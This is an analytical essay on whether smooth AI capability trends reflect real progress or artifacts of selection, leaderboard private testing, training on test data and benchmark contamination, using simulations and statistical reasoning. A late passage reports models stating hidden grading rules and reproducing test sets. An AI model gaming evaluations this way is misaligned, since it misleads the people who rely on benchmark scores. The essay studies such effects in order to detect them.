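When they divided the survivors into past winners and past losers, the winners went on to do better, even though no fund had any skill. A volatile fund that has bad luck is likely to land in the bottom tenth and disappear, so the volatile funds that remain are mostly the lucky ones. These survivors therefore have higher average returns than steadier funds in every year of the sample, which makes past returns seem to predict later ones.

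Up to this point, the simulation matched the real studies. Hendricks and his co-authors then sorted the same imaginary funds into eight groups. The worst group now did better the following year than the groups just above it, because many of its members were volatile survivors. From the worst group to the best, later returns first fell and then rose, forming a J on a chart. Real funds showed no such dip, so the selection explanation failed this finer test. Their later returns rose almost steadily from the worst group to the best, as they would if differences in performance were genuine.

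The simulation's rule for closing funds was another weakness. *Mutual Fund Survivorship* (Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues, 2002) cites evidence that US funds tended to close after several poor years rather than one. A fund with two bad years then disappears, while one with a bad year and a good year survives. The survivors therefore include many funds whose luck reversed, which makes past returns seem to predict later ones less well than they really do. Brown and colleagues had already shown that a multi-year rule could have this effect.

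Carhart and colleagues checked which way leaving out closed funds biases the results, using records of 2,071 US funds from 1962 to 1995 that included closed funds. Each year they ranked all the funds by the previous year's return. The top tenth then beat the bottom tenth by 0.63 percentage points a month. When they kept only the funds that survived to the end of 1995, the difference fell to 0.52 points. Leaving out the closed funds therefore weakened the pattern, although it had been expected to create it.

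In *Survivorship Bias and Attrition Effects in Measures of Performance Persistence* (1998), Carpenter and Lynch reached a similar conclusion with simulations adjusted to match the US fund industry. Even under a one-year closure rule, the false pattern was never as large as the one in recent studies of real funds.

### Setting the rules from independent data

Changing the closure rule reversed the result in finance, and a simulation of AI progress could be just as sensitive to the rule for shelving models. A developer might shelve a model if it trails the record on one important benchmark, or only if it trails on most of them. Under the first rule, more of the published models will have been lucky on that benchmark. The researcher can't choose the rule that best reproduces the trend, because the simulation is meant to test whether selection produced the trend.

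Almost any simulation can be made to fit if it has enough adjustable rules. In the example with constant ability, raising the noise from 2 points to 31 would make the frontier rise by 30 points as the number of results grew from 10 to 100. That match is not good evidence for luck unless the noise level is realistic. Researchers can measure the noise by running one model several times and allowing for the size of the test. On a benchmark with hundreds of questions, they would find far less than 31 points.

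Evidence from outside the trend can set most of the rules:

| Rule in the simulation | Evidence that can set it |
|---|---|
| Noise in the scores | Repeated runs of the same model, and the number of test questions |
| Number of attempts behind each record | Submission logs of public leaderboards |
| Which tasks the builder keeps | The builder's written criteria and its list of rejected tasks |
| Which results developers leave out | Outside tests of the same models on benchmarks the developers did not report |
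| Which models developers hold back | Internal release records, or accounts by former staff |

A researcher can base some of the simulation's settings on evidence, since anyone with access to a model can measure noise and METR has described how it chooses tasks. But developers rarely disclose how many models they train for each one they release, or how much better an unreleased model is. For these settings, the researcher should run the simulation across the whole plausible range and report which values reproduce the trend. If the trend appears only when developers hold back nine models in ten, readers can judge whether that is believable.

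Another safeguard is to set the rules using one benchmark or period and test them on another. If rules fitted to coding results from before 2024 also reproduce the scatter and largest jump in later mathematics results, the match is more convincing, because the researcher could not have adjusted the rules to fit those results.

### Why a match doesn't identify the cause

In a case from evolutionary biology, the simulation did match. According to Huss's chapter on the episode, *The Shape of Evolution*, the work began at a 1972 meeting at the Marine Biological Laboratory in Woods Hole, Massachusetts, where palaeontologists were struggling to find real patterns in raw fossil data. The ecologist Daniel Simberloff proposed comparing the data with a null hypothesis, meaning a model without the effect they wanted to detect, and David Raup wrote the program.

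In *The shape of evolution*, Gould, Raup and colleagues (1977) used the model to grow evolutionary trees in which every lineage was as likely to split in two as to die out. They divided each tree into clades, each made up of an ancestor and its descendants, and compared these with clades in the fossil record. They wanted to measure how much order a simple random system produces, so they could subtract it before looking for particular causes.

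The random clades closely resembled the real ones. In both, clades that arose after the living space had filled up, and later died out, were most diverse about halfway through their existence, while clades that arose before then peaked earlier in their existence. The real clades differed in that their diversity fluctuated somewhat more and those still alive were much larger than the extinct ones. The size difference might mean that the survivors were better adapted, but Gould and colleagues could also reproduce it by changing how the simulation randomly chose which lineages founded clades.

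John Huss's dissertation, *Experimental Reasoning in Non-Experimental Science* (2004), describes the comparison as a visual argument and says critics later attributed the resemblance to the scaling of the model. But even a perfect match would have shown only that random branching can produce such shapes, so the shapes alone are poor evidence for any particular cause. It would not have shown that real lineages split and died out for no reason, since each extinction had its own causes, such as a change of climate or a new predator.

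The same limit applies to AI trends. If irregular progress and realistic selection produce a line as smooth as the real one, selection is enough to explain the smoothness. Regular progress may be enough too, and we can compare the two by counting how often each reproduces the real trend. Suppose the published slope and largest jump fall within a narrow range of the real values in 300 of 1,000 runs with irregular progress, and in 450 of 1,000 runs with regular progress. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5 in favour of regular progress. This is weak evidence, since a reader who began with even odds would raise the probability of regular progress only from 50% to 60%.

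A simulation that fails to reproduce the trend can be more informative than one that succeeds. If irregular progress almost never produces so smooth a trend under any plausible selection rules, selection is unlikely to have made irregular progress look smooth. The researcher has to try a wide range of irregular processes before concluding this, because selection smooths frequent small jumps much more easily than rare large ones.

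To find out which process produced the trend, researchers would need data from before the selection. A developer's dated scores for all its internal models, including those it never released, would show whether ability rose by 12 points at once or by 3 points a quarter.

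## What have simulations of AI evaluation found so far?

Simulations have shown that developers can raise their scores by publishing only the best of several versions, that a method for spotting faster progress often gives false alarms, and that hiding test questions can make some scores more misleading. No published simulation seems to have started from irregular progress and reproduced both the slope and the smoothness of a real AI trend.

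Three studies come closest. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) simulated developers who privately test several versions of a model. Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden speed-up in AI progress to see whether their capability index would reveal it. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market of AI companies, test builders, customers, investors and regulators.

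| Study | True ability | Selection and scoring rules | Output | Comparison with real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Differs at random between versions | Developer publishes only the best version | Expected top score | Small live test on the leaderboard |
| Ho and colleagues | Rises steadily, then faster | Each model takes a random quarter of the benchmarks, and scores near 0% or 100% drop out | Detection delay and false alarms | Same method applied to real scores |
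| Dave and colleagues | Grows with companies' spending | Published scores never fall, and private tests weigh skills differently | Gap between scores and customer satisfaction | Real data informed some settings, but no test of its predictions |

### Choosing the best of several private versions

Chatbot Arena is a website where users see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores on a scale like the one for chess players. If one model's score is d points higher than another's, its chance of winning a vote is

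P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 50 points therefore means winning 57% of the votes, and a lead of 100 points means winning 64%.

Singh and colleagues found that some developers tested many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena before a release and didn't have to publish all the scores. Between January and March 2025, they identified 27 private models from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google.

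One paper estimated the effect of private testing by simulating versions of a model with an average true score of 1,200, generating votes for each and recording the highest score. With 20 versions, the highest score was about 50 points above the score with no private testing. A summary in the same paper puts the gain at about 100 points with only 10 versions. If the scores follow a bell curve, the two results imply standard deviations of about 27 and 65 points, so they can't come from the same assumptions.

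LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed the 100-point figure, objecting that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily and that this choice determined the result. It instead estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. A rough calculation supports the size of that estimate. With 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 6 points, and the highest-scoring of 50 identical models would on average score 14 points too high.

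Much of the disagreement is about what counts as bias. LMArena's figure measures only the gain from luck, whereas the simulated versions also differ in how much voters really like them. A developer that picks the most popular version has found a better model for the people who vote on the site, which LMArena considers a useful service. But the model's score may rise by more than its general ability. In a separate experiment, Singh and colleagues trained a model partly on data from the site. Its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that this test has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the result may not apply to the site.

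Singh and colleagues also tried private testing on the real leaderboard. They submitted two identical copies of a model called Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena pointed out that the confidence intervals overlapped. The difference is about 1.1 standard errors, which is ordinary noise. A developer that publishes the higher score still benefits from that noise. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, a difference of about 2.2 standard errors, so at least part of it is probably real.

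Both sides had an interest in the answer. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on LMArena's leaderboard, and LMArena was defending that leaderboard.

LMArena says that the effect of luck on a model's score shrinks as new users vote. If a model's first 3,000 votes put it 11 points too high, another 3,000 fresh votes should roughly halve the error. LMArena also planned to label a model's score "provisional" until it had received 2,000 fresh votes after release, if the developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel. A chart of frontier scores over time benefits from these corrections only if its author updates the scores recorded on the day each model was announced.

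The effect of private testing, like the gap between old and fresh tasks, changes a trend's slope only if it grows. With the spread implied by the 50-point result, testing 20 versions instead of one adds 50 points, but testing 50 instead of 20 adds only another 10. Private testing would therefore steepen a trend mainly while developers were adopting it.

Testing several versions of a model could also make a trend smoother. In November 2024, a Google model took first place on the leaderboard on the 14th, an OpenAI model replaced it on the 20th, and another Google model took the lead back on the 21st. Singh and colleagues think a company could hardly top the leaderboard twice in a week without testing several versions at once. If developers release these versions one after another, one large advance can become several small records. But the simulation doesn't follow scores over time, so it can't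 show how much smoother the trend would become.

### Detecting a speed-up

Ho and colleagues asked how soon their index would reveal a sudden doubling in the pace of AI progress. They generated artificial data in which they knew the true pace:

1. Ability rises by about 0.55 units a year, the rate they had found in real data, and then suddenly speeds up. In their main example this happens at the start of 2027.
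2. Benchmarks get harder at the original pace throughout.
3. Several hundred models, spread over ten years, each take a random quarter of 30 benchmarks. Random noise makes the results less regular, and scores below 5% or above 95% drop out.
4. The researchers estimate the index from these scores and fit two joined straight lines to the frontier models, letting the data choose the date of the break.
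5. If the second line is steeper than the first by more than a set factor, they count a speed-up as detected.

In simulations with moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the pace of progress within two to three months if all models sped up. Noise had the largest effect on detection time, and an eightfold increase in noise made detection take about four times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models sped up than when only a quarter of them did. Surprisingly, the method took about as long to detect an eightfold increase in pace as a doubling.

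The method also raised many false alarms. When Ho and colleagues generated data without any speed-up, it still detected a speed-up in 38% of cases on average, and in 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. Some of the quick detections may therefore have been false alarms that happened to coincide with a real speed-up, which could help explain why the size of the speed-up mattered so little.

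An alarm is therefore only modest evidence of a speed-up. Even if the method caught every real speed-up, an alarm would be only 2.6 times (1/0.38) as likely with a speed-up as without one. It would raise a 10% probability of a speed-up to about 23%. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag possible speed-ups for further investigation and combining it with other evidence.

The same caution applies to the April 2024 break in the real data. Its speed-up of 1.95 times was just below the study's threshold of 2, so it didn't count as a detection. A slightly lower threshold would include it, but the false alarm rate would be at least as high as at 2. The case for a real change in 2024 therefore depends more on the accelerations in time horizons and mathematics results than on this break.

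These experiments test the fitting method but include very little selection. Models appear at random dates, benchmarks get harder on a fixed schedule, and no developer withholds a weak result. In reality, benchmark builders would probably write harder tests sooner if models suddenly improved, which could change the delay and the false alarm rate.

### Giving benchmarks different score curves

Ho and colleagues varied the noise, the size of the speed-up and the number of models, but not the shape of the curve that links ability to scores. They built their index on the assumption that this curve is S-shaped for every benchmark, although its steepness can differ. In a 2026 online discussion, a critic of the index doubted that chess puzzles, science questions and long programming tasks would all follow one shape, and proposed a simulation to test whether the assumption matters.

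A simple example shows how the wrong shape can create a false speed-up. Suppose ability rises steadily and the score on a hard benchmark rises by 20 points a year, from 10% to 90%. The true curve is therefore a straight line, but the analyst assumes an S-curve with a slope of 1 and reads ability from its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)):

| Year | Score | Estimated ability | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|
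| 0 | 10% | −2.20 | |
| 1 | 30% | −0.85 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.00 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 70% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 90% | 2.20 | 1.35 |

Progress seems to speed up by a factor of 1.6 in the last year, although the true pace is constant. With many benchmarks, errors like this partly cancel out, because at any time some benchmarks are near the middle of their range and others are near the ends. A false speed-up is more likely to remain if the shape changes systematically from easy benchmarks to hard ones.

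In the proposed simulation, researchers would keep true progress steady, give easy and hard benchmarks slightly different curves, and then estimate the index in the usual way. If small differences between the curves produced a large false speed-up, the break in 2024 would look much less reliable. If a false speed-up appeared only with distortions far larger than any in real benchmark scores, the index could be trusted more as evidence that progress sped up.

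The critic expected the 2024 speed-up to survive changes to the curve and thought this would confirm little. But if the speed-up disappeared, that would be strong evidence against it. Nobody appears to have published the simulation yet.

Ho and colleagues ran a related check on real data, replacing the S-curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. The line predicted left-out scores about as well as the S-curve, with an R² of 0.868 against 0.864, which suggests the two shapes can't be distinguished using this data. The check doesn't test the critic's main concern, because both versions give every benchmark the same basic shape.

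### A simulated market for AI evaluation

Dave and colleagues built a much broader simulation, in which scores influence what companies build and what customers buy. It runs for 40 rounds, each representing a month, and includes six AI companies, a test builder, the media, a regulator, four kinds of investor and 51 groups of customers.

Every company has a level of ability in six areas: reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and agentic tasks (carrying out work in several steps). Each round it divides its budget between research, safety and product development. It doesn't know how much each area counts towards each benchmark score, so it guesses from past scores and adjusts its spending. In one version, language models decide for the companies, investors and regulator, while the other uses fixed rules. The fixed-rule version takes little enough compute to allow 50 runs of each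 condition, compared with 10 for the main language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The simulation starts with four benchmarks and adds nine more. Each benchmark uses its own weights to measure a weighted sum of a company's abilities in six skills, with some random noise. The published score is the highest measurement so far.

Customers choose products partly from published scores, but their satisfaction depends on the companies' true abilities, weighted by each customer's needs. The main result is the gap between a benchmark's published score and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs best match it.

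Dave and colleagues used the simulation to compare public test questions with private ones. In their model, private questions weight the six skills somewhat differently, and their scores are noisier and arrive three rounds late. The change in weights represents several real differences between public and private tests, including memorised answers and training aimed at the public tests.

In the runs with language models, switching from entirely public to entirely private benchmarks narrowed the gap on 10 of the 13 benchmarks. It widened the gap on the other three, which test instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning, in all 10 runs. With fixed rules, the switch narrowed the gap on 9 benchmarks.

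The reason for the exceptions is easiest to see in an invented example. Suppose a company has an ability of 0.5 in knowledge and 0.7 in reasoning. A public medical test gives knowledge a weight of 0.65 and reasoning a weight of 0.35, so the company scores 0.57. If the private version changes the weights to 0.45 and 0.55, the score rises to 0.61, although the company is no better at medicine and its customers are no more satisfied. In general,

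change in the gap = c · (private weights − public weights)

To check that the weights caused the pattern, Dave and colleagues kept the public weights but left the delay and noise in place. Each benchmark's gap then grew in 40% to 70% of runs, roughly what chance would produce. Because the rules were fixed, they could also score the same final abilities with both sets of weights. This rescoring accounted for at least 93% of the change in the gaps, so private questions barely changed the companies' actual abilities.

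The list of exceptions also depends on which benchmarks the simulation starts with. When Dave and colleagues added a test of specialist knowledge to the opening set and used fixed rules, the gap never grew on the clinical and legal tests, but it grew on instruction following with every opening set they tried. The results also depend on the customer needs they chose. Counting only safety-focused customers changes the classification of four of the 13 benchmarks. The finding that private tests can increase some gaps is therefore more reliable than any prediction about a particular kind of test.

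### What 40 rounds added to the prediction

Dave and colleagues then checked whether they needed the full simulation to predict how much each gap would change. They built a simpler "null" model in three steps:

1. Use finished runs to learn how a company's starting ability in a skill and its initial budget predict its final ability in that skill.
2. Multiply the predicted final abilities by the difference between the private and public weights.
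3. Compare the resulting predictions with the actual changes in runs left out of the first step.

This model explained 97.4% of the variation in how much the gap changed across 208 comparisons. Using the final abilities from the full 40-round simulation instead raised the figure only slightly, to 97.6%.

The check can't show that the rounds don't matter, because most of the variation is between benchmarks and both models use the same fixed differences in weights. If the standard deviation of the benchmarks' average changes were six times that of the changes from run to run, a list of those averages would explain 36/37, or 97%, of the variation without modelling any company. Dave and colleagues also say that the pooled figure doesn't test what the rounds contribute.

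Other checks suggest that the rounds do contribute something. Predictions made directly from starting abilities, without the learned growth, get the direction of change wrong on three of the 13 benchmarks. With fixed rules, the simple model explains 88.0% of the variation and the full simulation explains 92.2%. When every company starts with the same abilities, the figures are 95.5% and 97.5%, although this comparison uses only six runs.

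All these percentages measure agreement with the simulation's own results, which is a more basic limitation for someone studying capability trends. Even 100% agreement would not be evidence that real companies and customers behave this way. Dave and colleagues describe the simulation as a way to generate hypotheses and say that it does not predict any real market.

The rise in scores is also built into the simulation. Its growth rules raise average ability from 0.36 to 0.58 over the 40 rounds, and the running maximum prevents published scores from falling. A steadily rising line would therefore not help to decide whether selection produced the real trend. The simulation does suggest that a slope could become too steep if new tests gave increasing weight to the skills in which companies were already strongest, because scores could then rise faster than satisfaction.

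### The missing study

Ge and colleagues fitted their models to METR's real results, but the fitted models include no rules for choosing tasks, withholding AI models or reporting results, so they can't be used to estimate how much selection contributed to those results.

METR's time horizons would suit the missing study, since METR has described its tasks and its fitting method. The simulation would need to reproduce the 207-day doubling time for the 12 frontier models from GPT-2 to o3, how far those models lie from the trend line, and the largest jump between successive records.

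The trend's smoothness alone may be easy to reproduce without selection. If ability rises in equal steps of J doublings, and developers release models at random points along the steps, the models typically miss the trend line by J/√12 doublings. The real line's R² of at least 0.96 over nearly 12 doublings implies a typical miss of up to about 0.7 doublings, which is what steps of 2.4 doublings would produce. A fivefold jump about every 16 months could therefore fit a straight line as well as the real data do, provided the measurements were exact. Selection is needed to explain the smoothness only if the true jumps were larger or measurement noise accounted for much of the scatter.

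The study could use the following design:

- True ability: one version with steady progress, several with jumps of one to six doublings at the same average pace, and others with slower average progress.
- Tasks: METR's actual mix of task lengths and number of attempts, with a simulated builder who adds tasks that models may manage within one or two years.
- Models: several competing developers who each test between one and 30 versions and publish the best, a range that covers the 27 private versions Singh and colleagues found at Meta.
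- Training for the test: an effect that raises success on familiar tasks, with its size taken from comparisons between old and fresh tasks.
- Fitting: both of METR's fits, the logistic curves and the trend line.
- Validation: settings chosen using models released before 2024, then tested on the slope, scatter and largest jump of later ones.

For each version of true ability, the researchers would report how often the simulated trend matched the real one on slope, scatter and largest jump at once. Separate matches would not be enough, because one set of selection rules might reproduce the slope and another the scatter. Dave and colleagues' published code could be a starting point because it already records true ability alongside published scores. It would still need realistic tasks, developers who withhold models, and a comparison with METR's data.

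## Can an artifact pass these tests, and can a real trend fail them?

No published simulation separates selection from steady progress, so most of the evidence about AI capability trends has to come from forecasts, fresh tasks and independent suites. An artifact can pass all three tests if the habits that produce it stay the same, and a real trend can fail them if its causes change or the new test measures something else.

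### When selection works the same way next year

Suppose true ability rises by 5 points a year, and task selection and training for the test add another 7. The published score then rises by 12 points a year, and a forecaster who extends the line will be right for as long as the extra 7 points keep coming. In general,

published slope = slope of ability + yearly contribution of selection

A forecast tests only the combined effect of ability and selection. A correct forecast is unlikely if the trend line only fit noise by luck, so it is evidence against chance and overfitting. But it is about equally likely if the trend reflects ability or stable selection, so it gives almost no evidence about which of the two explains the trend.

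METR's data may contain a bias of this kind. Joel Becker, who works at METR, suspects in *Straight lines on graphs* that it explains part of the apparent speed-up in 2024. He thinks test and training tasks have become more alike because both must be easy to check automatically. He considers the measured progress real but thinks it covers an increasingly narrow range of tasks, and he expects a more representative set to show slower progress. The need for easy checking won't disappear next year, so forecasts from the measured trend could stay accurate even if Becker is right.

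This can explain only so much of a long trend, because an artifact in the slope accumulates. If half of the nearly 12 doublings between GPT-2 and o3 were artifactual, o3's real horizon would have been about two minutes instead of 110, and people who used it for programming would probably have noticed. A smaller bias, or one that began only a year or two ago, would be much harder to spot. An artifact in the smoothness doesn't accumulate. For example, researchers who stop improving a method once it beats the record can hide jumps of the same size year after year.

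### Trends that people steer towards

A forecast can also come true because people work to fulfill it. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip company Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year until 1975. It did, according to the Computer History Museum's *2015: Moore's "Law" prevails for 50 years*, and Moore then revised his prediction to a doubling every two years. Chip companies came to treat "Moore's law" as a benchmark they had to meet to keep up with their rivals.

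*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes how the US semiconductor industry built its technology roadmaps around Moore's law, which helped companies, investors and governments coordinate their plans. Moore called the law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Mollick (2006) traces how foreign competition helped establish it as a fact within the industry.

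In *Does Reality Drive Straight Lines On Graphs*, the blogger Scott Alexander asks whether such lines describe progress or drive it. He compares Moore's law to a control system, like a thermostat. After a big advance in one area, companies can relax elsewhere, and when progress stalls they spend more until it recovers. No single invention then visibly changes the chart, even if the industry depended on it.

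A steered trend is not an artifact, since chips did come to hold more transistors. Steering also can't produce every trend people want. An essay in the magazine Logic credits part of Moore's law to silicon, because smaller circuits use less energy, give off less heat and run faster. Shrinking electrical grids or solar panels doesn't bring the same gains.

Alexander knew of no reliable way to tell a steered trend from an unsteered one, but one of his examples suggests a test. If voters insist that the air get 2% cleaner every year and someone invents a better filter, politicians can regulate car makers less strictly. Cars then get cheaper, while the air still gets 2% cleaner a year. For AI, researchers could check whether developers spend more when progress falls below the trend and less when it rises above it.

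How a trend recovers from an interruption can also suggest whether companies are aiming for a target. Suppose a measure rises by 10 units a year and then stops for a year. If companies have no target, the measure might resume its old pace and stay 10 units below the old line, whereas companies with a target would try to catch up. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* found such a catch-up in optical cables, where rapid growth after a pause led back to the earlier trend. But ideas can also accumulate during a pause and take effect together afterward, so catching up doesn't prove that companies had a target.

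Nobody could have deliberately steered towards METR's line before METR published it in March 2025, so such steering can't explain the trend since 2019. Developers may still have steered towards something related, such as beating a rival's latest model. One participant in the online discussion *Do you think the x-axis being a release date is more mysterious* doubts the comparison with Moore's law, because investment in chips grew much more steadily than investment in AI. Now that the line is well known, it may influence the progress it predicts, since optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, as Sarma and colleagues point out.

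### How a real trend can fail

A real trend fails a forecast when its cause changes. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model what would happen if AI developers' computing power grew more slowly:

future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth / past compute growth)

If the growth rate of computation halves, a seven-month doubling time becomes 14 months. Under OpenAI's spending projections, the forecast date for a one-month time horizon moves from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability the delay is seven years, because AI systems reach that milestone later, so more of the growth towards it happens during the slowdown.

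The model assumes that progress in training methods depends on computing power and not on researchers' labour, so it rules out a future in which AI systems greatly speed up AI research. Kwa and colleagues think such a speedup is likely once time horizons reach tens of hours. Either change would make the old trend line a poor forecast, even if every past measurement was sound.

A real trend can also disappear on fresh tasks that demand something different. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) tested versions of the language model OLMo 7B saved at different stages of training. One test measured word prediction directly from the model's probabilities, and another asked the model which word should come next. Scores on the direct test soon levelled off at a high value, but scores on the questions kept rising. A researcher who saw the later rise on the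 questions and checked it with the direct test could wrongly conclude that it was an artifact.

Independent suites can disagree because their domains improve at different rates. Becker suggests that initial training on large amounts of text improves many abilities together, while later training mostly improves the fields a company chooses. If companies concentrate on programming, a programming suite will have a steeper slope than a suite of office work, and both slopes may be real. The disagreement would then be evidence that capabilities are not improving uniformly, but not that the improvements are artifacts.

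### Five hypotheses and four tests

The table shows what to expect from each test under five hypotheses. A trend passes the simulation test if plausible selection rules rarely reproduce it in simulations that leave out the real progress it seems to show. An overfitted curve follows accidental features of the data.

| Hypothesis | Advance forecast | Fresh tasks | Independent suites | Simulated selection |
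|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable real trend | Pass: the causes continue | Pass if the tasks need the same ability | Pass within a domain; other domains may differ | Pass: selection alone adds too little |
| Real trend with a change of pace | Fail: the old slope no longer applies | Pass: the change appears on old and new tasks | Pass: suites show the change at about the same date | Pass: unchanged selection rules rarely create a break |
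| Overfitted curve | Fail: the accidental features don't recur | Fail: new tasks bring different noise | Fail: each suite has its own noise | Fail: random data often fit a flexible curve equally well |
| Growing optimization for the test | Pass until further training stops helping | Fail: developers haven't trained for these tasks | Mixed: fail unless developers also train for the other suites | Fail: realistic training effects reproduce the slope |
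| Stable selection | Pass: the same rules apply next year | Pass if the same builder chooses the tasks | Pass only if builders share the same habits | Fail: realistic rules reproduce the trend |

A trend can pass the first three tests whether it is real and stable or produced by stable selection. Only the simulation clearly distinguishes the two cases, and its result depends on whether the researcher has thought of the right selection rules.

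### One combined judgement

Suppose a reader starts by giving each hypothesis a 20% probability, and a trend then passes all four tests. The numbers below are invented for illustration. The middle columns give the probability of passing each test under each hypothesis, and the last column gives the updated probability of each hypothesis if the tests are independent.

| Hypothesis | Forecast | Fresh tasks | Suites | Simulation | Updated probability |
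|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable real trend | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 68% |
| Change of pace | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 17% |
| Overfitted curve | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1% |
| Growing optimization | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3% |
| Stable selection | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 11% |

Each hypothesis's updated probability is its starting probability times the four numbers in its row, divided by the sum of these products for all five rows. For a stable real trend, the product is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.054. The five products sum to 0.079, so the updated probability of a stable real trend is 68%.

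This calculation assumes that, under each hypothesis, passing one test doesn't make passing another more likely. That is doubtful for fresh tasks and independent suites, because a bias that all builders share will probably survive both tests.

To allow for this, suppose a trend that passes on fresh tasks has a 0.6 chance of also passing on independent suites under growing optimization or stable selection, the same as for a real trend. The suites then no longer help distinguish these three hypotheses. The probability of a stable real trend falls from 68% to 60%, and that of stable selection rises from 11% to 19%.

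Without the simulation, the figures are 44% and 33%, so three successes leave the reader only slightly more confident in a stable real trend than in stable selection.

### Giving every model the same practice

Researchers can learn more by changing the suspected cause and keeping everything else as similar as possible. If they suspect that newer models do better because developers trained them for the test, they can give old and new models the same practice before testing them. *Training on the Test Task* (2024) did this and compared the models' accuracy, A, using

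A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

C is the computation used in initial training, r is the accuracy of random guessing, and N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones. The constants α and c describe how accuracy rises with computation, and θ is the newer models' advantage at equal computation. Newer models were well ahead at first, but the advantage vanished after the researchers trained every model on the same task-specific data. This is direct evidence that training models for a test can steepen a trend over time.

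In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) equalized practice without a separate training set. Each model first practised on one solved example, then trained on the benchmark's questions without seeing the answers. Its own most common answer to each question was counted as correct. Before this practice, further-trained versions of a mathematics model scored on average 27 points higher than the original. Afterwards the gap nearly disappeared, although one version, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, kept its lead.

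The practice may have removed an unfair advantage, or it may have taught the original model the skills the others had already learned. Some of the 27 points may also come from differences between the published test set-ups. But the practice did more than fit the models to particular questions, because the scores were almost the same when Wang and Heckel used half the questions for practice and tested on the other half.

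### Old models and missing results

Researchers can also remove most of the advantage from training on the test by running old and new models on fresh tasks, as Recht and colleagues did with new photographs. The tasks need a wide range of difficulty, because old models would fail nearly all of them if they were all just beyond today's best model.

Testing models on a developer's servers can expose the tasks to the developer. *Position: Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes* notes that until spring 2023 OpenAI could by default train on data users submitted through its API, including researchers' hardest test questions.

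Including unreleased models and unreported results tests directly for selection. Unreleased models would reveal any large advances that developers released in small steps. If developers report mainly the benchmarks on which they do well, adding the unreported scores should lower the trend. But developers sometimes leave out high scores too. According to *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026), they stopped publishing scores on two old coding tests, HumanEval and MBPP, because their models typically scored 95% to 100%.

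### Dating models by completion

Changes in the delay between finishing a model and releasing it can change the slope of a trend plotted by release date. Suppose ability doubles five times between two models finished 30 months apart. The company releases the older one after eight months and the newer one after two, so the release dates are only 24 months apart. The doubling time is six months by completion date but 4.8 months by release date. A constant delay would shift the whole line later without changing its slope.

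Completion dates could also reveal that a company finished several models at once and released them one by one. Researchers would need a consistent definition of "finished", because developers often continue training a model after the initial stage. The date a model's training data ends is a rough substitute for its completion date, but the gap between the two dates can change too.

### Before and after a benchmark becomes a target

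Once companies start competing on a benchmark, researchers can compare it with a similar benchmark that companies ignore:

effect of targeting = change in slope on the target − change in slope on the other benchmark

Suppose scores on two benchmarks each rise by 10 points a year. After companies begin competing to advertise high scores on one of them, its scores rise by 18 points a year and the other's by 11. The estimated effect of the competition is (18 − 10) − (11 − 10), or 7 points a year. This estimate is valid only if the two rates would have changed equally without the competition, and if researchers know when it began. That date may be hard to establish. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions, but Sarma and colleagues report that the mathematicians who wrote problems for it learned this only on the day OpenAI announced o3's results.

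Comparing a model with its predecessor can show whether developers are training more for a test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for signs that models knew hidden grading rules on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of computer tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro stated possible hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, did so on one. We would expect this rise if developers were training more for the test, but the counts are uncertain because each model had one attempt per task and an automatic judge identified the rules.

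The same study found that another model, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, could write out large parts of some test sets. Counting the questions it could write out as wrong lowered its average across 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first to last among four models. This correction is probably too harsh, because the model might have solved many of those questions anyway. On a school mathematics test, the correction lowered its score from 91% to 17%, but the published figures imply that it answered about 86% of the remaining questions correctly. Even 86% may overstate its ability, since it could have trained on questions that it didn't write out.

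Developers hold most of the data for these tests:

| Test | Data needed | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|
| Equal practice | Models that researchers can train further | Anyone for open models, otherwise the developer |
| Old models on new tasks | Working copies of old models and unseen tasks | Developers and test builders |
| Missing results | Scores of unreleased models and results on unreported benchmarks | Developers, and leaderboards that offer private testing |
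| Completion dates | Dates when each stage of training ended | Developers |
| Before and after targeting | Dates of access and training, and scores on a comparable benchmark | Developers and benchmark builders |

Outside researchers can equalize practice on open models without a developer's help, but most of the models in METR's frontier series are closed.
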